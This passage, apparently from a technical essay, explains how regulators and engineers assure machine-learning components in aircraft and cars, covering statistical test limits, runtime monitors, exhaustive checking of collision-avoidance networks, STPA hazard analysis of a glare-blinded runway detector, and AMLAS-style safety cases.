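| Sensitivity | Change in the output when the input changes slightly | Corner movement when the image gets 1% brighter |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs | Image counts for each sun height, sun direction and distance |

Unlike the other measures, data completeness describes the data rather than the model. The FAA still needs it, because nobody can measure performance in conditions that the test images don't include. In the slides, Pham also asks developers to protect the integrity of their data for future audits. EASA requires plenty of tests too, so the two regulators disagree less about what to collect than about which evidence should matter most.

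### The cruise-level network

Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, has applied the FAA's approach to a neural network. Its function, Recommended Cruise Level, suggests a good cruising altitude to the pilot, using a compact network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. The function is at level D because the pilot makes the decision. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the low stakes were deliberate and let Collins and the FAA work out what evidence a network needs without exposing anyone to much risk.

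Collins submitted a white paper that covered:

- the network's design, intended use and operating conditions
- the training data, how Collins collected and curated them, and the training procedure, including tools and settings
- test results for accuracy, reliability and the other requirements of an advisory function.

The two sides then agreed on a means of compliance, meaning the evidence that would satisfy the existing airworthiness rules. They recorded it in an issue paper, a document the FAA uses to address questions that arise in a particular project. The agreement applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum standards for types of equipment. Being only one part of a larger program did not lower the network's assurance level.

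This is a real precedent, but a fairly easy one. Darren Cofer, who co-wrote the account, works for Collins, and the account gives no error rates. Much of the submission was process evidence, despite the FAA's complaint. Collins could presumably also run the old algorithm to get the right answer for any number of test cases, which no algorithm can do for photographs of runways.

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that a learned component can satisfy even the existing DO-178C objectives at Level D, because only a limited subset of them applies. The FAA plans to move to more critical functions as it gains experience.

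### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the detector fails with the same small probability p in every hour of use, independently of the hours before. The chance of one clean hour is 1 − p, and the chance of n clean hours in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If p were large, a long clean run would be very unlikely. To get 95% confidence, find the value of p at which the run had only a 5% chance of happening:

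e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

After n hours without a failure, testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. For the targets that go with aviation's assurance levels, this comes to:

| Target, per hour | Level | Failure-free hours needed | On one device | On 1,000 devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | D | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
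| 1 in 100,000 | C | 300,000 | 34 years | 13 days |
| 1 in 10 million | B | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion | A | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The committee behind ED-324 gave other reasons for stopping at level C, but that is also roughly where direct testing stops being practical.

The original arguments, both from 1993, concerned ordinary software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that the test times for life-critical systems are impractically long. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, illustrated the same problem. If engineers start with no opinion about a system's reliability and it then runs for ten years without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for another ten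 without failing.

One failure during the test raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so showing a failure rate of one in 100,000 hours takes 54 years on one device instead of 34. This assumes the developers don't change the detector. If they retrain it to fix the problem, the new model has different weights, and they need a separate argument for counting any of the old model's failure-free hours.

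Testing is still useful at the higher levels. A detector that fails once in 200 landings will probably fail at least once in a thousand test landings. But a test record without failures can't establish the failure rates that matter most in aviation.

### Test conditions and flight conditions

It may seem odd to give a failure probability to a network that always gives the same answer to the same image. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains where the chance comes in:

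P(failure) = Σ 1[f(x) is wrong] · P(x)

Here x is an input and f(x) is the model's answer. The bracketed term is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and P(x) is the chance of meeting that input. All the randomness comes from what the camera sees. Pai expects regulators to require numerical failure targets for learned components, although aviation has never set them for ordinary software.

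The formula also shows the main assumption behind 3/n, that testers meet each kind of input as often as pilots will. Suppose the detector misses one runway in five when the tarmac is wet and the sun is low and straight ahead, and never fails otherwise. If such landings make up one in 10,000 of the tests, the detector fails once in 50,000 test landings, and the company will probably complete 10,000 test landings without a failure. It then sells the detector to an airline that flies every evening to a rainy coastal airport, where one landing in 100 is like this. With the same weights, the detector fails there once in 500 landings.

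Simulators can produce huge numbers of test hours cheaply, but someone still has to choose the mix of conditions. Simulated glare also has to affect the network the same way real glare does, and checking this requires real images.

### From images to landings

A detector's test score is usually per image, while safety targets are set per flight or per hour. Pai works through the conversion for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. The camera supplies 12 images in the time available, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. The safety analysis allows the system to miss the sign in 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

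If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, and the misses are independent, the system fails when there are seven or more misses:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. The system meets its target if p is below about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which lowers the failure rate to about 5 in 100,000.

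Testers then need enough images to be sure that a measured 0.1 isn't really 0.124. Pai allows an error of half the difference, 0.012, with a one-in-1,000 chance of exceeding it. By Hoeffding's inequality, 26,393 independent images are enough, which is quite practical to collect.

The same calculation gives a suspiciously low failure rate for the runway detector, whose requirement allows a miss in 2 of every 100 images. With 12 images and six needed, the result is about one failure in a billion landings, which would seem to meet the target for catastrophic failures.

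The assumption of independence is a problem because glare that hides the runway in one image will usually hide it in the next, taken a fraction of a second later. The network has no memory and applies the same arithmetic to almost the same picture, so it tends to repeat its mistake.

Suppose one landing in 1,000 is into strong glare, where the detector misses 80% of images, and on all other landings it misses 1.92%. The overall miss rate is still 2%. But in glare, the detector has a 98% chance of missing at least seven of the 12 images. It therefore fails on about one landing in 1,000, a million times more often than the formula predicts.

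Pai acknowledges that successive images aren't independent, and uses the formula only to set requirements. Testers have to verify those requirements on realistic sequences of images. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below 2 in 10,000 takes 15,000 separate encounters with a sign and no failures. At 12 images per encounter, the 26,393 images would cover only about 2,200 encounters. Pai's method also doesn't yet account for false alarms, so Pai calls the requirements "more optimistic than they should be". A company could reduce missed signs by requiring fewer detections, but this would produce more warnings about signs that aren't there.

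### A statistical certificate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose basing AI regulation on this kind of measurement. A public authority would set an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must withstand, such as glare or sensor noise. The developer would then compute an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system would pass only if that bound was below the acceptable probability.

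The computation starts from an image that the network classifies correctly. A program makes many randomly disturbed copies, runs each through the network and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these values follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, the program uses the normal curve to estimate how often a disturbance would make the network fail. It repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, all without access to the network's weights.

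The proposal usefully separates the political question of how much risk is acceptable from the question of whether a system meets the limit. Outsiders can repeat the test, and a developer can rerun it after every update.

The results are limited, though. Levy and Perl describe how the method would apply to a car's automatic emergency brake but report no measured failure rate. Their figures come from earlier work on the tools. On collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, small enough for an exact count, the estimates were within 1% of the true probabilities. The estimates took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours and ran out of time on slightly larger networks.

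That is useful accuracy for many purposes, but Levy and Perl set the brake's limit at one failure in a billion hours. They point out that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the number of images in advance. For a margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence, that number is:

ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At a million images a second, this would take about 73,000 years. The brake example also compares a probability per disturbed image with a limit per hour, without the conversion that Pai works out.

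A more basic problem is that the method starts only from images the network gets right. It measures how often noise makes a correct answer wrong, so a runway that the detector misses even in a clean image is never counted. Levy and Perl themselves list other limits: random sampling may miss a narrow region where the network fails badly, the normal distribution often doesn't fit language models, and the certificate doesn't cover conditions outside the agreed range.

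### Monitors and fallbacks

If nobody can show that the detector fails rarely enough, engineers can try to make its failures harmless by adding a runtime monitor. This separate, simpler component checks the model while it runs and switches to a safe fallback when something looks wrong. The FAA (2024) lists this kind of runtime assurance alongside the means of compliance in its roadmap slides.

Some monitors check the model's input. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for a simulated convoy of self-driving cars that read speed-limit signs. It measures how far the colours in a camera image are from those in the training images, separately for red, green and blue, and estimates how often an ordinary image would be that far away. If that estimate is 1% or less for any colour, the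 monitor flags the image as unreliable, and the car can fall back to a simpler form of cruise control.

By design, such a monitor also flags between 1% and 3% of ordinary images. On a runway camera that takes ten images a second, that would cause a false alarm every few seconds. Engineers could require several flags in a row before raising an alarm, but the monitor would then react more slowly. It may also miss images that the model gets wrong, because these aren't always unusual. A wet runway at dusk, for example, can have quite ordinary colours.

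Other monitors check the output. For the runway detector, a monitor could use the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and the runway's position from a database to estimate roughly where the corners should appear. If the detector's corners are more than 40 pixels from that estimate for half a second, the monitor blanks the display and warns the pilot. The estimate isn't accurate enough to replace the detector, but the monitor can use it to reject gross errors.

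This restores some of the traceability lost by using a neural network. Engineers can write "the system shall not display a runway more than 40 pixels from its expected position for longer than half a second", and link that requirement to a few hundred lines of ordinary code and their tests. They don't need to know why the network fails or to have foreseen the particular failure. This is a large advantage because, according to the FAA's roadmap, engineers may be unable to identify a network's anomalous behaviour in advance, which makes the usual failure mode and effects analysis difficult.

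The method has its costs. A 30-pixel error gets past the monitor, even though the requirement was 5. And the fallback has to be safe at the moment it takes over. A display that gives pilots an extra cross-check can simply go blank. A system that is guiding an airliner through fog at 50 feet has to hand over to something, either another guidance system that works in fog or a go-around, in which the crew breaks off the landing and climbs away. Go-arounds carry some risk of their own, so a monitor that triggers them needlessly could make flying less safe. (A detector and a monitor can also both work as specified and still confuse a pilot between them, which is a problem for hazard analysis.)

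### Networks small enough to check completely

Engineers can check some networks' answers before the flight instead of during it. In an example from Cofer (2023), a program called Marabou mathematically analysed a collision-avoidance network over whole ranges of inputs instead of samples. The network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction. But the analysis also found a case that random testing could easily miss, in which the network didn't turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

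Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, go further and check every input on a grid. They worked with simplified versions of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Its designers calculate the best advice for each situation in advance and store it in a table. The table needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, and current flight computers have around half a gigabyte, so engineers want to compress it into neural networks. The compressed version must not tell a pilot to turn towards the other aircraft, even occasionally.

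The safety net prevents this in three steps:

1. Train small networks on the entire table. There is no separate test set, because there are no unseen cases to generalise to.
2. Run the networks on every situation in the table and compare their advice with the right answer.
3. Store each situation that they get wrong, along with the right answer, in a small correction table.

In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest point on the grid and looks it up in the correction table. It uses the network only if the table has no entry for that point.

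For horizontal manoeuvres, the networks gave the right advice at 99.65% of about 2.2 million grid points, and the whole system took up less than 5 megabytes. For vertical manoeuvres, they were right at 97.77% of about 36 million points, and the system took up 223 megabytes, nearly all of it for the correction table. Both systems would fit on current hardware. With the correction table, both give the right advice at every grid point, however poor the networks are, because a worse network only makes the table longer.

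This is about as close as a neural network has come to the old regime. The table is a complete specification, and engineers can trace every answer to either a point they checked or a row they stored. A repair can be as small as adding one row, which leaves the advice in every other situation unchanged.

But the guarantee covers only the grid points. Between them, the system rounds, whereas the original table blends neighbouring values. Christensen and colleagues leave proofs for these in-between values to future work. Their horizontal system also fixes both aircraft at a single speed. They estimate that a full version would have about 1.2 billion situations for each part of the system, instead of 54,000.

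The more serious limit is that exhaustive checking needs a table of right answers. Even a 100-by-100-pixel image with 256 shades of grey has about 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, which is too many to check, and nobody has the right answer for each. The method works for networks that compress something people already know, but not for a runway detector.

### When two layers fail together

So the runway detector needs a second layer to catch its errors, and the value of that layer depends on when it fails. Suppose the detector and the monitor each miss one dangerous situation in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss together in:

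1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = one in a million

Now suppose that a tenth of the situations that defeat the detector also defeat the monitor:

1/1,000 × 1/10 = one in 10,000

The combined system is a hundred times worse than the first calculation suggests, though each layer on its own is as good as before. The combined failure rate depends on how often the monitor fails when the detector has already failed, and testers can measure that only in situations where the detector fails. To show that the monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000 of those, they need about 3,000 detector failures, and the monitor must catch them all. At one detector failure in 1,000 landings, that takes three million landings. They would need just as many to show a combined rate of one in a million directly, by the 3/n rule.

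A second layer can therefore make the system much safer without making its safety any easier to prove by testing. Butler and Finelli made a similar point in 1993 about programs that separate teams write for the same job. Engineers had hoped to multiply these programs' failure rates, but nobody could confirm by experiment that the programs failed independently at the very low rates that aviation needs.

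The alternative is to use the system's design to argue for independence. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a system that reads airport signs. Its developers upgraded it from level D to level C by replacing one neural network with two dissimilar ones. This technique is established in aviation and should help when one network has a weakness that the other lacks. But networks with different designs can still learn from the same images. If the training set has only six wet runways in low sun, both networks will probably be weak in those conditions. They may also share a camera, and a dirty lens will then impair both.

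The monitor that relies on satellite navigation is more plausibly independent, because glare affects only the camera and radio jamming affects only satellite navigation. The engineers still have to look for shared causes of failure one by one. For example, if the team that built the detector calculated the corner positions in its training images from the same runway database that the monitor uses, an error in the database could make both layers wrong in the same way.

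Nuclear power has long relied on layers of protection that are meant to fail independently, and its regulators take a similar approach to AI. In 2024 the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It builds on existing nuclear safety engineering and bases the care a system needs on the consequences of an AI failure and how much autonomy people give the AI. A network that suggests which pumps to inspect and leaves the decision to an engineer is close to the Collins cruise-level function. One that controls a reactor's cooling by itself would need protection that still works when the network is wrong.

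## Finding hazards when no part is faulty

Monitors and second networks protect an aircraft against a detector that gives wrong answers. But an aircraft can also crash when every part meets its specification. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued for decades that such accidents are common in systems that depend on software. If she is right, safety engineers had to deal with accidents that no faulty part had caused long before anyone put a neural network on an aircraft, and their methods should work for trained models too.

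### Accidents in which every part worked

NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in December 1999. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, explain the loss by an interaction between parts that all worked. The software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs shook these sensors and produced false signals. Engineers expected this, but nobody put it into the software requirements. The software also began reading the sensors early, to spread the processor's workload, so it registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. (The lander sent no data during its descent, so this is the most probable explanation, not a proven one.)

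Something similar happened to a Tupolev airliner in Moscow in 2012. Thrust reversers help slow an aircraft after landing, and a lock keeps them from opening in the air, where they would be dangerous. This aircraft touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches on its wheels did not register its weight, so the lock stayed on. The pilots expected the reversers to open as usual and increased engine power to brake harder. Instead the aircraft sped up and eventually hit a highway embankment.

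Leveson (2004) accepts that the usual model of an accident, a chain of events that starts with a failure, works well when physical parts break. Fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis both rely on that model, and both assume that a part behaves the same way alone as it does among the others. A careful analyst could have included false touchdown signals in a fault tree for the lander, but only after thinking of them. Perfect links from requirements to code wouldn't have prevented the loss either, because the necessary requirement was missing.

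For trained models, the argument is that safety belongs to the whole system, so the safety of a runway detector depends on what the aircraft does when the detector is wrong, late or gives no output. Engineers can work that out without knowing why the detector was wrong. Linking every weight to a requirement would be useful, but aviation has had accidents in which comparable links were complete and the requirements were bad.

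This argument is more persuasive about preventing harm than about repair. No part of the lander was broken, but engineers could have fixed it by adding a missing requirement and a few lines of code to ignore the leg sensors until the lander was near the ground. A detector that misses runways in glare can't be fixed that way. Leveson's approach is to look for the repair elsewhere, in the autopilot, the display or the crew's procedures. That can work if the rest of the system can cope with the detector's errors, and engineers have to analyse whether it can.

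### STPA on an approach into the sun

Leveson's method for finding these hazards is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person or a computer, gives commands to something and uses feedback to update its process model, its current picture of the thing it controls. Accidents often happen because that picture is wrong. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) describes how leg vibration produced a touchdown signal while the lander was still in the air, which changed the computer's process model to "on the ground" and led the computer to disable the thrusters.

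Suppose the runway detector now guides the autopilot during landing, a more critical job than the first issue of ED-324 allows. (The design and its numbers are invented.) The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent. They then list hazards, which Leveson and Thomas define as states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions:

- Loss 1: people are killed or injured.
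- Loss 2: the aircraft is damaged.
- Hazard 1: the aircraft sinks below its approach path near the ground (losses 1 and 2).
- Hazard 2: the aircraft lines up with something other than its assigned runway (losses 1 and 2).

"The detector misses the runway" is a possible cause of a hazard, so it does not belong on this list. Analysts who start from causes tend to overlook the ones they haven't thought of. Negating each hazard gives a constraint. For hazard 1, the aircraft must stay within 10 metres of its approach path when it is below 150 metres, or climb away.

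The analysts next draw the control structure, a diagram in which commands go down and feedback comes up. The crew, at the top, can engage the autopilot, choose a runway and take over. The autopilot sends pitch and roll commands to the aircraft. The detector is in the feedback path. In a design from *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), only the detector is learned. Ordinary software tracks the runway's corners from one image to the next and calculates the aircraft's position from them, while satellite navigation and a radio landing system provide other estimates. The analysts can treat the detector as a source of information that may be right, wrong, late or missing, without examining its weights.

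When the monitor withdraws the corner positions, a yellow caution light alerts the crew. Above 150 metres, the autopilot switches to satellite navigation. Below 150 metres, satellite heights aren't precise enough for landing, so the autopilot keeps its current rate of descent until the corners return or the crew takes over.

In the third step, the analysts take each command and ask in what circumstances it would be unsafe. There are four kinds of unsafe control action:

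| Kind | Autopilot: descend | Crew: take over |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Stays level when the aircraft is above the path | Leaves the autopilot engaged when it has no runway position |
| Given when unsafe | Descends towards a taxiway | Takes over in fog while the autopilot is guiding correctly |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Starts down before reaching the path | Takes over too late to climb away |
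| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Continues a steep descent after losing the runway position | Does not apply, because taking over is a single action |

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons: the controller breaks, its rules are inadequate, another controller gives it an unsafe command, or its process model is wrong. They also have analysts look for safe commands that the aircraft doesn't carry out properly.

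In the steep descent in the table, an aircraft is approaching at 70 metres per second. On a normal 3-degree path it would descend at about 3.7 metres per second, but it is at 103 metres, 3 metres above the path, so the autopilot is descending at 6 metres per second to get back to it. Then low sun on a wet runway blinds the detector for ten seconds. The monitor withdraws the corners, the caution light comes on, and the autopilot keeps descending at 6 metres per second. Ten seconds later the aircraft is at 43 metres, 20 metres below the path. The crew see the caution but do not take over, because on every earlier flight it came on higher up, where the autopilot switched to satellite navigation.

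No part has failed. The detector is allowed to miss 2 of every 100 images. A three-minute approach at ten images a second produces 1,800 images, so a ten-second gap in detection means 100 missed images. If that happens on one approach in ten, it adds about 0.6 percentage points to the overall miss rate. The monitor and the autopilot met their specifications. The crew also followed their procedure, which was to take over if the autopilot disconnected, and it stayed connected.

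A component-by-component analysis would have a row for this detector failure: "no output; monitor withdraws guidance; autopilot holds; crew takes over; minor". Every entry is reasonable for a gap of half a second. The autopilot has its own rows, but they list ways it can break, and it holds a descent by design. An experienced analyst might still notice the problem. STPA makes this more likely, because one of its four questions is what happens if the autopilot continues a command for too long.

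The analysts can now write requirements. Below 150 metres, the autopilot must climb away if it has had no runway position for one second. The caution must show what the autopilot is following. The detector needs a limit on consecutive misses, since an average over all images doesn't restrict how many occur in a row. Each requirement links back to a scenario, an unsafe command, a hazard and a loss, which is traceability in the ordinary sense even though no link leads to a model weight.

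Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe action provably complete. The four kinds cover the ways a command can be wrong but not the circumstances, so analysts still have to think of conditions such as glare. *Integrating Vision Systems and STPA for Robust Landing and Take-Off* (2024), which applies the method to camera-guided drones, considers low light, blocked views and sensor noise. Leveson and Thomas also write that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, plus many more, and at much lower cost, but they are judging their own method. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which builds on STPA, describes it as labour-intensive and dependent on experts.

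### Working as designed, but not well enough

Carmakers' main safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Another standard, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers systems that work as designed and still cause harm, under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* that a car can meet ISO 26262 and still be hazardous because it perceives its surroundings poorly. ISO 21448 also covers misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee, but not deliberate attacks.

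The standard defines a functional insufficiency as a limit in the system's capabilities or specification, and a triggering condition as something in the surroundings that turns this limit into hazardous behaviour. For the runway detector, the insufficiency might be that it relies on a strong contrast between the runway's edge and the grass. The triggering condition would then be low sun on wet tarmac, which makes the edge and the grass equally bright. The detector also had this weakness on every sunny afternoon, but it did no harm then.

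Engineers sort scenarios by whether they know about them and whether they are hazardous. For known hazardous scenarios, they look for the triggering conditions and judge whether the system's response is acceptable. If it isn't, they change the system or restrict its use, and test again. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios with methods such as long test drives or random variation in a simulator, and each one they find moves to the known group. The detector's problem with wet tarmac and low sun was unknown until it first missed a runway. If the team collects the 500 extra images, retrains the detector and verifies it, the scenario may move to the known, non-hazardous group.

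The awkward part is deciding when to stop looking. Borg and colleagues describe a final step in which the company estimates how likely it is to meet unknown scenarios that lead to hazardous behaviour, and accepts the remaining risk if that is small enough. One possible estimate, which statisticians named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is:

chance that the next approach shows a new condition ≈ conditions seen exactly once / approaches observed

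Suppose 10,000 recorded approaches have revealed 12 triggering conditions, five of which occurred only once. The chance of meeting a new condition on the next approach is about 5 in 10,000, or 1 in 2,000. This estimate depends on the recorded approaches resembling future ones and on the team having recognised every triggering condition in the records. It doesn't show how dangerous a new condition would be.

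ISO 21448 applies to systems with or without machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. The guidance addresses both malfunctions and insufficiencies and relates them to how people develop AI. It covers deriving safety requirements for an AI component, judging whether the data are good and complete enough, building safeguards around the component, testing it, and assembling the evidence for the vehicle's safety. In these terms, having only six training images of wet runways in low sun would be a possible cause of the detector's insufficiency, which links the hazard analysis to the data records.

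### Turning records into an argument

By this point a developer has hazard lists, data logs, training curves and test results, but a regulator who receives them still has to work out why they should show that the system is safe. The developer explains this in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of ..." that a system is safe for a given use in given surroundings.

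*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separately defines the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test result. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and people often leave it out.

AMLAS, which comes from the University of York, divides the work on a learned component into six stages. For the runway detector they might look like this:

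| Stage | Work on the detector | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide what the landing system needs from the detector | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system and its surroundings |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translate those needs into pixels and images | Requirements for the model; results of expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | Collect and check three separate sets of images | Data requirements and their justification; log of how the team produced the data |
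| 4. Learning | Train several models and choose one | Development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model on images its developers have never seen | Verification log and results |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model and test the whole landing system | Log of erroneous behaviour; integration test results |

EASA asks for most of these records too. AMLAS adds a pattern for the argument at the end of every stage, in which the developer has to explain why the records are sufficient and state the assumptions and trade-offs. If later tests go badly, the team returns to an earlier stage, possibly as far back as the requirements.

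Stage 2 is difficult. The hazard analysis showed that the autopilot must not use an old runway position when near the ground. For the model, this might become "below 150 metres, the detector shall not miss the runway in more than ten consecutive images", and somebody has to justify the limit of ten. Hawkins and colleagues also point out that some errors matter more than others. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30. On an approach, a 5-pixel error that makes the aircraft seem too high is worse than one of the same size that makes it seem too low, because the autopilot will descend if the aircraft seems too high.

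A fragment of the detector's safety case for stage 5 might read:

- **Claim:** In daylight, including low sun, the detector places all four corners within 5 pixels in at least 98 of 100 images.
- **Argument:** The test images have the same mix of conditions as the airline's flights, the developers never saw them, and there are enough of them to make a lucky result unlikely.
- **Evidence:** A comparison of the images with the airline's flight records; a log of who had access to the images; and a test in which the detector missed 0.9% of 15,000 independent images. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below 1.9%.

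Writing down the argument shows what the claim depends on. If the airline adds a rainy coastal airport, the comparison with flight records no longer holds, and neither does the claim, even though the detector and its score haven't changed. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) criticizes the common practice of reducing the assurance of a neural network to a test on held-out data, which can't support a safety case by itself.

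AMLAS covers only the learned component, which limits its use for accidents without a faulty part. Its argument rests on the explicit assumption that the system requirements given to that component are correct. Developers have to show this in the safety case for the whole aircraft. A company could therefore produce an excellent AMLAS case for the detector and still have an autopilot that holds a steep descent in glare. AMLAS also concentrates on offline supervised learning, like the first issue of ED-324.

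UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, applies safety cases to whole autonomous products such as driverless cars. It has long lists of topics, hazards and common mistakes that the safety case must address. It requires independent assessment but doesn't prescribe a test or a pass mark.

### Trials on learned systems

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA to a simulated delivery drone that learned to fly by trial and error. A single network controlled the whole flight, so there were no separate navigation and obstacle-avoidance controllers to put in a control structure. They instead divided the mission into phases (take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, landing), listed the four kinds of unsafe action for obstacle avoidance, and varied the conditions to see which of these actions occurred.

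In still air, the drone got past a single tree on all 20 flights. With a cluster of three trees, its success rate fell to 90%. Wind was worse:

| Wind, metres per second | Flights past the tree that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues mostly blame steering that was too weak or too strong. They conclude that the drone is safe to use in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles like those in its training. That seems too generous, because if the 95% success rate means 19 successes in 20 flights, the true failure rate could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence.

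The more interesting result comes from still air, where the drone had a 100% success rate but sometimes flew closer to the tree than the required 25 centimetres. The analysts caught this problem, which the success rate didn't reflect, because they had put the minimum distance in their hazard list before looking at the results. However, engineers who had never heard of STPA would probably have tested a drone in wind. The study doesn't compare STPA with ordinary testing or report the results of retraining the drone with more wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that they found correlations between conditions and failures, with little insight into what caused the network's decisions.

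Other researchers have found that STPA needs extending for learned systems. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a survey, reports that most studies analyse only what happens after deployment. Such studies miss hazards that begin in data collection or training, such as those created when a contractor marks the wrong runway threshold. The survey proposes a version called DeepSTPA, which also covers development, and demonstrates it on systems including a learned emergency brake.

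Borg and colleagues tested AMLAS by building a complete safety case for SMIRK, an emergency brake for pedestrians that runs in a simulator. They believe theirs was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people who hadn't created it. Even with very restricted operating conditions, the safety case was large, with 34 separate pieces of documentation. They draw three lessons from the work:

- Simulated training images are especially weak as examples of scenes without a pedestrian. (A simulator contains only the objects that somebody put there, while a real street has bins, posters and shadows.)
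- Measures of how well a network detects objects are unintuitive, and the team needed training to interpret them.
- The formula for choosing the best model contains a judgement about safety, such as how many needless stops are worth one missed pedestrian, so the team has to agree on it.

The last lesson is useful for anyone who wants to trace a decision. In ordinary software, such a trade-off might be in a requirement, but in a machine learning system it may be in a script that ranks candidate models, where a later investigator could easily miss it.

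SMIRK shows that a small research team can finish such a safety case, but not that the brake is safe on a real road or that the team would have built a worse one without AMLAS. It is also unclear how many companies would do the work. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and Smart (2022) interviewed 30 people who work on machine learning in industry about their first reactions to STPA and failure mode and effects analysis. They concluded that both methods could usefully structure how companies handle social and ethical risks, but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace.

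*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest case for analysing whole systems. AUC, the area under a curve, is a common score for how well a model separates two groups, such as harmful and harmless outputs. The paper synthesises existing research on disasters, including Chernobyl, the space shuttle Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX. It finds six recurring problems: organisations underestimate risks, reward growth over safety, are always in a rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers are repeating all six, for instance when they treat a benchmark score as proof of safety.

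The point about operators applies to the approach in glare, where the design relied on the crew to notice that the autopilot had lost the runway. Kroll and colleagues write that people make poor backups for automation because those who aren't actively in control become complacent and lose track of the situation. AMLAS also tells developers to consider automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, before they count a person as a safeguard.

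A study that looks only at disasters can't show how much rushing and rewarding growth raise the risk, because it leaves out the many organisations that do both without causing a catastrophe. But one accident in which every part met its specification, such as the Tupolev landing, is enough to prove that working parts don't guarantee a safe system.

### The missing pass mark

STPA produces no failure rate that an aircraft maker could compare with aviation's targets. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which applied STPA and failure mode and effects analysis to image generators, notes that STPA does not focus on likelihood. Equally thorough analyses of a safe aircraft and a dangerous one might look much the same.

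Leveson and Thomas leave out probabilities because a failure rate makes sense for parts that fail at random, such as a valve that wears out, and they argue that software and people don't fail this way. Their argument is only partly right for software, since Pai's formula gives the detector a failure probability based on how often pilots encounter the images it gets wrong.

The scenario from the hazard analysis can therefore be a starting point for numbers. Suppose recorded flights show that one landing in 5,000 has ten seconds of blinding glare below 150 metres. Suppose also that the autopilot is making a steep correction in one of ten such cases, and that half of all crews would misread the caution:

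1/5,000 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 1 in 100,000 landings

The company can measure the first factor and perhaps the second, but it can only guess the third unless it tests many crews in a simulator. A total that includes a guess can look more exact than it is, which is a good reason not to base the analysis on such a total. The preferred approach in STPA is to remove the scenario. If the autopilot reliably climbs away after one second without a runway position, the company doesn't need to estimate how many crews would have misread the light.

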